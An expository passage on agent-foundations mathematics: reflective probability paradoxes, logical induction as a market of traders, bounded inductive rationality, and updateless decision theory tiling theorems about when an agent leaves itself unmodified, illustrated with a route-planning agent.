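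The sentence $K$ from above, "my probability is below 1", shows why. Consider a world in which $P$ is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. If $P(\ulcorner K\urcorner)$ were below 1 there, the principle would make that fact certain. But $K$ states that fact, so $P(\ulcorner K\urcorner)$ would be 1, a contradiction. Hence $P(\ulcorner K\urcorner)$ is 1 in every such world. If the reasoner gave these worlds positive probability, it would also give positive probability to $P(\ulcorner K\urcorner) \ge 1$, and by the weaker converse $P(K)$ would be 1. Worlds where $K$ is true, and $P(\ulcorner K\urcorner)$ is therefore below 1, would then have a total probability of 1. The worlds where $P$ is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle would have probability 0, which contradicts the assumption.

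The reasoner thus satisfies a principle but assigns probability 0 to that principle and its own coherence both being true. It cannot fix this by treating the combination as new evidence, because one cannot condition on something with probability 0.

One could instead state trust as a conditional. If a reasoner learns that the rational credence in a claim is 0.9, it should presumably adopt 0.9. Ideally, a route planner would treat a smarter successor's probabilities the same way. But Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* derives a paradox from even very weak principles of this kind, together with plausible assumptions about conjunction and proof. Keeping the conditional form requires giving up one of those assumptions.

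### Choosing actions, and putting them off

The 2013 construction contains no rule for choosing actions. The obvious addition is to calculate the expected utility of each action, given that the agent takes it. Commenters on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* tried this and found problems. In one example, option A yields 10 if a certain sentence is false and 0 if it is true, while option B always yields 5. The sentence is "my probability is below 0.1", so its probability is 0.1 and A's expected utility is 9.

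Even so, the reflection principle allows an agent that is certain to choose B. Inside its language, such an agent gives A a probability smaller than any ordinary fraction, and it can believe that the sentence would probably be true if it chose A, which makes A worth less than 5 by its estimate. The agent takes B, and since it never tries A, it never finds out that it was wrong. The principle constrains the agent's ordinary beliefs, but not its beliefs about what would follow from an action it is certain not to take.

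The procrastination paradox also comes back. Suppose a parcel has no deadline and each day's planner uses the same reflective $P$. Let $E_n$ be the claim that some planner delivers the parcel on day $n$ or later. The planner on day $n$ delivers the parcel if $P(\ulcorner E_{n+1}\urcorner)$ is below 0.99, and otherwise leaves it for later.

Suppose $P(E_5)$ were below 0.99. A delivery from day 6 on is also a delivery from day 5 on, so $P(E_6)$ would also be below 0.99. By the reflection principle, the reasoner would be certain of this, and therefore certain that the planner on day 5 delivers. $P(E_5)$ would then be 1, which contradicts the assumption. So $P(E_5)$ is at least 0.99, and the same argument works for every other day. Every planner therefore waits, and the parcel never arrives, although each planner is at least 99% sure that it will.

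The probabilities are still coherent, because the reasoner can place its weight on worlds where the delivery happens on a nonstandard day. A deadline would force a delivery by the last day, because the last planner has nobody to leave the job to. Fallenstein and Soares had this kind of failure in mind when they counted a probabilistic system among the attempts that the paradox defeated. According to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, another way of letting programs reason about each other's probabilities has the same weakness, because it is consistent for every agent to leave a button alone while the system's answer is that someone eventually presses it.

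A similar problem affects a theory of truth that uses degrees of truth instead of probabilities. *Infinitesimally False* recounts Greg Restall's proof that a version of the theory with quantifiers is $\omega$-inconsistent, which means it can imply that some number has a property while also implying that 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number lack it. *Infinitesimally False* argues that logicians gave up on the theory too quickly, but the fault is hard to excuse when an agent has to use the theory to deliver a parcel.

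### What was still missing

Yudkowsky wrote in his announcement that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. He wanted a computable version and a worked account of a self-modifying agent that used it.

A faster way to calculate the same $P$ could not have met the first demand, because no program can compute $P$ to any desired precision. Suppose one could. It could then go through all sentences in order, as in the random construction above, and for each one accept either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that was clearly not improbable given its earlier choices. This would produce a complete and consistent set of axioms extending $T$. J. Barkley Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this. Logical inductors, which came three years later, are computable because they become coherent only in the limit.

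The second demand seems harder to meet, even with unlimited computing power. The reflective reasoner already knows each of its own probabilities to any precision, so it learns nothing from a successor that uses the same $P$. The route planner had to judge a successor whose conclusions it could not work out for itself, and the reflection principle does not apply to that case.

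## How can a reasoner give probabilities to mathematics it has not yet proved?

A route-planning program may have read the code that will replace it but have no time to run that code. What the planner knows already determines whether the code will skip an address, but it still needs a probability because it hasn't worked out the answer. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. An agent faces it whenever it predicts the result of a computation it has not finished, including its own future reasoning.

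*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons why someone may know a program but not what it will output. The program's input may depend on an unseen coin toss, so that only an observation will help. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is even, so that thinking for longer will help. Standard probability theory handles only the first kind of uncertainty. Its axioms require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. If the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because a true statement of arithmetic follows from any statement. A reasoner that obeys the axioms must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

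If we drop this requirement until someone has proved the implication, the theory doesn't specify which probability to use before then, when the planner needs one.

### What earlier proposals could not compute

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described the probabilities that a reasoner should have after thinking forever. He wanted the probabilities to be coherent and the reasoner to generalise. As it sees more instances of "every $x$ has property $\psi$", until it has seen them all, its probability for the general claim should approach 1. Marcus Hutter and colleagues supported this second requirement and proposed an assignment of probabilities in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no program can compute their assignment, even as the limit of improving guesses.

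Tarski's theorem implies that no program can meet both requirements. Suppose a program's daily guesses settled on probabilities that met both. A statement that a finite calculation can check, such as 2 + 3 = 5, would get probability 1 if true and 0 if false. A general claim would get probability 1 if all its instances had probability 1, and 0 if any instance had probability 0. Repeating this step for more complicated statements would give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood 0. A sentence of arithmetic would then be true exactly when the program's guess for it eventually stays above one half. Arithmetic can express that condition, since it can describe any program, so it could define its own truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

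Garrabrant and colleagues keep coherence in the limit and give up Gaifman's second requirement. Suppose the replacement never skips an address on any possible order, but the planner cannot prove this general claim from its axioms. Then the planner's probability for the claim will stay below 1 however many orders it checks.

### Beliefs as market prices

The classical Dutch-book argument is too strict for a reasoner with limited computing time, because a bookmaker can exploit such a reasoner by knowing a theorem it hasn't proved. Logical induction therefore requires only that the reasoner not be exploitable by bookmakers whose computing time is also limited.

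In this framework, each sentence is a share worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day $n$, the reasoner sets a price $P_n(\varphi)$ for every sentence $\varphi$ and must buy or sell at that price. A slow "deductive process" outputs a growing list $D_n$ of theorems, such as all those with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

The bookmakers are programs called traders. A trader reads the prices and places orders, such as buying three shares of one sentence and selling two of another. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day $n$ in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch suddenly from buying to selling when a share reaches 50 cents.

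To value a trader's holdings before all the proofs are in, Garrabrant and colleagues look at every "world" that is still possible. A world labels each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with $D_n$. It may still contain a contradiction that the deductive process has not exposed. A trader exploits the market if the set

$$\{\text{value in } W \text{ of its holdings after day } n \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ still possible on day } n\}$$

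has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the share for "the replacement visits every address on the test order" costs 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day 40. A trader that buys one share a day has spent at most 20 dollars by then and can lose no more than that. From day 40, each share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. Prices that stay at 50 cents after the proof therefore fail the test.

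If shares paid out only when a proof appeared, their prices would measure how likely a sentence is to have a proof, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains. Suppose the axioms prove "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ separately. A trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once the proof of "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" appears, these shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world. The trader has made a profit even though neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ will ever be proved.

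### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

The algorithm begins by listing every possible pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, so the list includes every efficient trader. On day $n$ it runs the first $n$ programs up to their limits. If a program produces a valid trading strategy in time, the algorithm uses that strategy. Otherwise, that trader does nothing.

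Some traders would take unlimited risks, so the algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some remaining world. It then merges all the copies into one large trader, the "trading firm", in which trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The most the whole firm can lose is

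$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2 \text{ dollars}$$

What remains is to find the day's prices. The algorithm looks for prices that do not change under the rule

$$\text{new price} = \text{old price} + \text{shares the firm would buy at the old price}$$

where the new price is cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the firm contains two traders. At price $p$, one buys $2(0.6 - p)$ shares and the other buys $0.3 - p$, where a negative number means selling. The rule leaves the price unchanged at $p = 0.5$. The optimistic trader then buys 0.2 shares, the pessimistic one sells 0.2, and the firm as a whole does nothing.

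When there are many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the firm's orders are continuous. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The exact prices might not be fractions that a program can write down, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Over all days, the firm gains at most 1 dollar.

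This limits every trader in the firm. For example, trader 3 with a budget of 5 dollars has a weight of $2^{-8}$, or 1/256. If it gained 1,000 dollars in some world, the firm would receive about 3.91 dollars from it and lose at most 2 dollars on everyone else, for a total above 1 dollar, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, trader 3 with this budget can never gain more than $3 \times 256 = 768$ dollars.

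### A distant digit of π

Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "the $10^n$-th digit of $\pi$ is a 7". It takes almost no time to write down, but with known methods the time needed to compute the digit grows roughly tenfold each day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if no efficient rule can pick out cases in which 7 comes up more or less often than one time in ten, then $P_n(\varphi_n)$ converges to 1/10.

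To see why, suppose the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is repeatedly 15 cents. A trader sells one share, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, and then sells a share of the current $\varphi_n$. After a thousand sales it has received 150 dollars and paid out about 100. If the price is repeatedly 5 cents, the trader buys instead, paying 50 dollars and receiving about 100. Its losses are limited, because it never has more than one unsettled share and the proportion of 7s approaches one in ten, but its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the market. The actual proof uses a trader that increases its orders gradually as the price moves away from 10 cents, which keeps them continuous.

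For each digit, the probability moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process has settled the answer. If someone found an efficient way to tell whether these digits are odd, the price would have to approach 20 cents for odd digits and zero for even ones before then, or a trader using the method would profit. Nobody has proved that the digits of $\pi$ are as unpredictable as the example assumes.

### What the prices learn

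The other theorems have similar proofs, each describing an efficient trader that would exploit the market if the theorem were false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that if an efficient method can find a pattern in logic, a trader can use the pattern to make money until the prices reflect it.

The simplest case is convergence, where the price $P_n(\varphi)$ of every sentence $\varphi$ approaches a limit $P_\infty(\varphi)$. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price and gain at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, so theorems get probability 1 and contradictions get 0.

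A slow program could achieve that much by listing all proofs. What distinguishes a logical inductor is that it gets ahead of the proofs. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\varphi_n) = 1$$

however long the proofs are. Let $\varphi_n$ be "the replacement's route for order $n$ visits every address", and suppose this is true for every order. One can prove each sentence by running the replacement, which might take years for a large order. The planner, if it is a logical inductor, will still come to give $\varphi_n$ a probability near 1 by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, after checking enough of them.

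This is close to what the Vingean principle requires, since the planner comes to trust routes it has no time to work out. But the theorem gives no time by which that trust is justified. A replacement that handles a million orders correctly and then starts skipping addresses fails the theorem's condition, but during those million orders it looks the same as a replacement that meets it.

A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related. If the replacement chooses exactly one of the north road, the south road and the ferry for each order $n$, the sum of the inductor's probabilities for the three choices on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even while the planner does not know which route the replacement will take.

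The calibration theorem applies to any efficiently written sequence of sentences that the axioms can prove or disprove. Suppose infinitely many of these sentences have prices between two values $a$ and $b$, such as 0.79 and 0.81. If the proportion of true sentences among them converges, its limit is between $a$ and $b$, inclusive. But the proportion may not converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a separate unpredictable digit decides whether each block is entirely true or entirely false. A price of 0.5 is sensible throughout. But if the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the fifth block is false, the proportion drops to 9%. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps coming back arbitrarily close to the range from $a$ to $b$.

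If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, for example, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total, but there would always be a world consistent with what had been proved so far in which all its shares were worth a dollar each. A logical inductor can therefore predict observations as well as theorems, by treating each future observation as a sentence the axioms leave open. Its limiting probabilities give any sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives it.

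### Trusting a later self

A program computes the logical inductor's probabilities, so arithmetic can express statements about them, and the inductor assigns probabilities to those statements too. Suppose that on each day $n$, $P_n(\varphi_n)$ lies between two bounds by some margin, which may shrink to zero over time. Then the probability the inductor assigns on day $n$ to $P_n(\varphi_n)$ lying between those bounds approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If $P_n(\varphi_n)$ instead lies outside the bounds by such a margin, that probability approaches 0.

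A margin is again enough to handle the liar sentence, which here amounts to "my price on day $n$ is below 80 cents". As $n$ grows, the sentence's price on day $n$ approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from betting on which side of 80 cents it will fall. These prices are computable, unlike the probabilities of Christiano and colleagues' reflective reasoner, but the logical inductor's estimates of them become accurate only over time.

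For beliefs about the future, let $f(n)$ be a day later than $n$, such as $2^n$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference between today's price and the expected later price shrinks to zero:

$$P_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big] \to 0$$

A Bayesian cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower its probability for a claim, on average, and in the long run a logical inductor cannot expect further thought to do so either.

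The self-trust theorem adds a condition. Let $s_n$ be 0 if the later price of $\varphi_n$ is at most $p$, and let it rise continuously to 1 as that price goes slightly above $p$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\, s_n\big] \ge p\;\mathbb{E}_n[s_n] - \text{an error that shrinks to zero}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if not. Roughly, if the planner supposes that it will later be more than 90% sure of something, it is now at least 90% sure of it under that supposition. A proof-based agent would need $\Box P \rightarrow P$ to trust its later proofs in this way, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that in general.

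The gradual switch allows a justified exception. Suppose $\varphi_n$ amounts to "my price for this sentence on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and today's reasoner should judge it false in that case, whatever its later self believes. A rule with a sharp threshold would require today's reasoner to defer to its later self even here.

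The theorem guarantees less than the word "trust" suggests. It covers only the same pricing program on a later day, not a successor with different code. It also concerns only beliefs, and a successor could have excellent beliefs and use them to keep the vans' mileage low. It does not show that the later beliefs are accurate on any particular day. And if the chance of a later price above $p$ shrinks to zero, both sides of the inequality do too, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything about what the planner would believe given such a price. This limitation matters because the planner's designers might worry about exactly these unlikely changes of mind.

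### What the criterion leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day it simulates more traders and searches blindly through lists of prices. Its guarantees also weaken quickly for traders further down the list. The argument that limits trader 3 to 768 dollars gives trader 1,000, with the same budget, a limit of more than $10^{300}$ dollars.

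The trader in the $\pi$ example shows how long convergence could take. If settling digit $N$ takes about $N$ days, a trader that makes its first sale on day 5 must wait until about day 100,000 to learn the outcome. Its second sale then concerns digit $10^{100{,}000}$, so the third comes after about $10^{100{,}000}$ days. Other traders may correct the price sooner, but the theorem does not specify when.

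No program can calculate a deadline for every theorem either. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and calculate a day after which the sentence's probability must stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence has a proof. A second program could then search for a proof while checking, for ever smaller margins, whether the probability is outside the margin after the deadline. If the sentence has a proof, the search finds it. If it doesn't, the probability converges to a limit below 1, so the check eventually finds a violation. The second program would therefore decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do for axioms that can describe arbitrary programs.

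A logical inductor's early beliefs can be arbitrarily bad. If we set every price on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day, or from any finite number of them. If the planner has to choose a replacement on day 23, its designers can't conclude anything about that choice from the fact that the planner satisfies the logical induction criterion.

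*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do nor a useful estimate of how much computation a task requires. Work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have supplied such a limit, such an estimate or a practical implementation. The theory also has no rule for deciding what the reasoner should think about or do.

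### From beliefs to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to decisions. An agent faces a series of choices. In round $t$ it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

Hypotheses take the place of traders. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions. On average, and in the long run, its estimates must not exceed the rewards it actually gets. And if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence for rejecting it. To get this evidence, the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation in some set $M$ of test rounds and keeps a record:

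$$\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - \text{promised reward})$$

The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known payment $x_t$ or a bet that pays 1 if the $2^t$-th binary digit of $\pi$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly $x_t$. Its record stays at zero, so from some round on the agent's estimates must be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average and this hypothesis's record rises, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent must therefore estimate about 0.5 or $x_t$, whichever is larger, and earn that much on average. If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent must earn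 at least 0.6 on average, which requires betting when the payment is 0.3 and taking the payment when it is 0.7, with exceptions that become rare.

The theory also handles a choice that a logically omniscient agent cannot. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses A, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose A would also know that B was worth 1, and would choose B instead. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take A, because the hypothesis that recommends A always delivers its promised reward of 0.5, while one that recommends B with a promised reward of 1 earns nothing whenever the agent tests it.

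Compulsory testing also addresses a problem from the previous section, where an agent was certain to choose the worse option and never discovered its mistake. A hypothesis that predicts a higher reward from the other option would force this agent to try it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent with limited computing power can meet their conditions. They also prove that if some option always guarantees a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much. When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle on any pattern of play, including cooperation, that gives each at least what it could secure alone.

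The main limitation for self-modification is that the agent learns to maximise only the current round's reward, while the benefits and harms of a new successor come mostly in later rounds. A hypothesis might also promise a high reward for installing an unproven replacement. The agent would have to follow that advice many times before it could reject the hypothesis for good, but it could not repeat the test, because the replacement would be making the decisions from then on.

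## When will an agent that maximises expected utility leave itself unchanged?

An agent that can try a replacement only once must judge it beforehand. The Löbian obstacle does not stop agents that reason with probabilities, but that alone does not show that they would leave themselves unchanged. In 2025, Demski and colleagues tried to show that they would. Their theorems concern agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), because an agent that uses a more ordinary decision theory can have a good reason to rewrite itself even when its reasoning is flawless.

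### A coin toss that rewards a rewrite

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts others perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules from the start.

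Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 100 = 45$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying only loses 10 dollars. An agent that first updates on what it sees and then maximises expected utility will refuse. That is true of both standard theories of choice: causal decision theory, which values an action by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which values it by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it.

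Suppose such an agent learns on Monday that Omega will toss the coin on Tuesday. It can predict that it will refuse to pay, so its present program is worth 0 dollars. A rewrite that forces it to pay is worth 45 dollars, so the agent should install that rewrite even if it costs 44 dollars. The fault is in the agent's way of making decisions, which does not tile, and not in its goal or beliefs.

Anyone with a copy of a program can predict what it would do by running it. Threats create the same problem even without a perfect predictor. A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the agent to carry it out, but after an attack, the agent only loses by retaliating.

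This is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues that a realistic agent never adopts a worse policy. In their model, each percept depends only on the history and the latest action, but Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads, which is not part of the history.

UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the reason for the rewrite. The agent responds to an observation $o$ with

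$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's name for its own policy and $p$ is its prior. The agent never updates $p$ on $o$. It uses $p$ to estimate how well things would go if its response to $o$ were $a$. When $o$ is heads, the estimate is 45 for "I pay" and 0 for "I refuse", so the agent pays. The formula makes sense only while the agent is unsure of its own response.

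### One response at a time, or all of them together

Dai soon found problems that this rule gets wrong. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

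Pressing green twice is best, but the rule treats the two responses separately because "first time" and "second time" are different observations. Let $q$ be the probability the agent assigns to its other response being red, and suppose the agent regards the two responses as independent. Green is then worth $10(1-q)$ dollars and red is worth $5q$ dollars, so red is better whenever $q$ is above two thirds. At $q = 0.8$, green is worth 2 dollars and red is worth 4. The agent therefore presses red both times, which confirms its belief that its other response would probably be red.

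Dai's first rule is now called UDT 1.0. His correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big)$$

With two buttons and two observations there are four policies, and the one that presses green both times is best. But the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of observations. The route planner with 40 parcels could receive $2^{40}$ different reports in a day. Even if it had only two possible responses to each, the number of policies would have about 330 billion digits.

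### A model of rewriting

Demski and colleagues describe an agent by its responses to observations, and they count its memory as part of each observation. A self-modifying action forces particular responses to other observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks identical from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so.

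A planner chooses a van on Monday and a road on Tuesday. Its policy might be to load the small van on Monday while installing a patch, and to take the north road on Tuesday. If the patch forces it to take the south road, its "effective policy" is to load the small van, only pretend to install the patch, and take the south road on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues write this as $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$ and assume that every policy has exactly one effective policy, which rules out patches that overwrite each other in a loop.

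They also assume that the world is fair. The first fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An agent may lose utility for walking east, since it can walk elsewhere, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, because no theorem of this kind could hold in a world that rewarded agents for rewriting themselves. But the assumption excludes some realistic cases, such as the rival firm that opens its loading docks only to a planner with the right code, and any benefit from making the same decisions with less computing.

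Their first theorem is that, under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. This is because a self-modifying policy has the same effective policy as its unmodified counterpart, $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$, so the two have the same value. The agent might still install a patch when the two tie, but the patch does no harm according to the agent's own prior.

This establishes little about trust, because an agent that fixes all its responses in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. A real agent would have to do some of its thinking on Tuesday. The Vingean principle implies that a useful theorem has to cover later choices that the agent can't predict.

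UDT 1.0 leaves those choices open, but the button problem shows that it sometimes ought to rewrite itself. If the first press could also force the second to be green, doing so would be worth 10 dollars instead of 4. The second theorem therefore excludes such problems by assuming "Policy Coordination". Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button problem violates this because pressing green twice is better overall, but each green press looks worse than red when considered separately.

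Given fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. If it did, its effective policy would be just as good overall, so the harmless double would look at least as good as the modification, contradicting the strict preference. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this either, because the agent trusts itself on the basis of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

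### Trusting a choice one cannot predict

The third theorem comes closer to an agent that reasons about its own way of deciding. It replaces Policy Coordination with more specific assumptions, five in all:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot install a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless double would be if the agent were already going to give the forced response.
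- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent learns only that its later response will be the one that belongs to the best pair of responses, without learning which response that is. It must then expect at least as much utility as the best pair is worth.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it chooses by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it need not know what the rule will pick.

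For the planner, let the probability of delivering on time be as follows.

| | North road | South road |
|---|---|---|
| Large van | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Small van | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Let $a_m$ be the action of loading the small van and installing the patch, $\hat a_m$ its harmless double, and $\bar a$ the south road. In shortened notation, with $a$ ranging over Monday's actions that don't modify the planner and $a'$ over Tuesday's roads, the proof is

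$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}(u \mid a_m) &= \mathbb{E}(u \mid \hat a_m,\ \bar a) \\
&\le \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(u \mid a,\ \bar a) \\
&\le \max_{a'}\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(u \mid a,\ a') \\
&\le \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(u \mid a,\ \text{the road in the best pair}) \\
&= \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(u \mid a,\ \text{the road that looks best on its own}) \\
&= \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(u \mid a)
\end{aligned}$$

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, installing the patch is worth the same as loading the small van and taking the south road anyway, which is 0.5.
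2. If the planner is going to take the south road, it can do better by loading the large van, for 0.6.
3. If it can choose the road too, it gets the best pair, the large van and the north road, for 0.9.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, it expects at least 0.9 on learning only that it will take "the road in the best pair".
5. By Action Coordination, that is the same road as "the road that looks best on its own".
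6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the planner is already certain that it will take the road that looks best on its own. The condition adds nothing, so it can drop it.

The last line is the value of the best ordinary action on Monday, which is at least 0.9. The first three steps show that no patch is worth more than that action, so a patch that forces the north road would at best tie with it. The planner can therefore wait until Tuesday to choose a road, without first working out which one it will take.

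### How much the agent has to believe about itself

The fourth step asks a lot. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 20% chance that its calculation on Tuesday will mistakenly favour the south road. With the large van loaded, it would then expect

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

A patch that forces the north road is worth 0.9, so the planner should install it. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this kind of doubt. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

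An overconfident planner can satisfy the assumption as well as an accurate one. If the planner wrongly expects Tuesday's choice to be worth 0.95, the proof still holds and the planner declines the patch. The theorem shows that such an agent will leave itself unchanged, but not that it should.

The restriction on self-modifications is just as serious. Replacing the planner's routing method would change its responses to a trillion possible reports, but the theorem allows a change to only one. Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction can be relaxed considerably, but doubt that it can be removed for agents that learn, because an agent never reaches a time when it has observed all the consequences of a permanent change. In the proof, the agent also forms expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' reflective probabilities could make that rigorous, but nobody can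 compute them.

Action Coordination still excludes the button problem. In the best pair, the second press is green, but red looks best when that press is considered alone. An agent that meets such problems may be right to rewrite itself, so this limit seems to come more from UDT 1.0 than from a defect in the theorem. Demski and colleagues present these results as mathematical sketches.

*Communication & Trust*, a follow-up from the same year, drops the separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. Instead, the agent can assign any action some probability of disrupting its computation. This fits real programs better, since routine server maintenance could erase part of a planner's memory, just as a deliberate rewrite could. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

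An earlier theorem by Sam Eisenstat does not assume a perfect reasoner. His agent uses a logical inductor's estimates to choose 0 or 1 on each turn, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices. In the long run, the agent expects to gain nothing by letting another efficient algorithm choose its next few actions. Later choices affect total utility less and less, so the expected gain would trivially shrink to zero if the theorem did not rescale utility on each turn.

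"Next few" means a fixed number, however long the agent has been running. The proof extends the agent's trust one step at a time, and each extra step requires more of the inductor's estimates to be accurate at once. The rival algorithm also has to be simple enough for the agent to work out the rival's choices in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover a cleverer successor. Since utility depends only on the actions the agent takes, the model can't include a predictor like Omega.

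### Whose prior, and how good is it?

An agent that decides after updating needs only its current beliefs. An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) also needs a prior, by which it judges every action for as long as it runs. According to *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a page on the web forum LessWrong, UDT works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives high probability, but in some senses it does not learn.

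The difficulty is worst for beliefs about mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of $\pi$. It asks the agent for 10 dollars if the digit is odd, and pays the agent 100 dollars if the digit is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. The digit is odd, and the agent eventually calculates this. If its prior gave both cases a probability of one half, it pays anyway. If Omega returns with the same digit every week for a year, the agent loses 520 dollars. Under its prior, the policy had an expected value of $0.5 \times 5{,}200 - 0.5 \times 520 = 2{,}340$ dollars, but that figure includes winnings from an even digit, which the agent can now prove was impossible.

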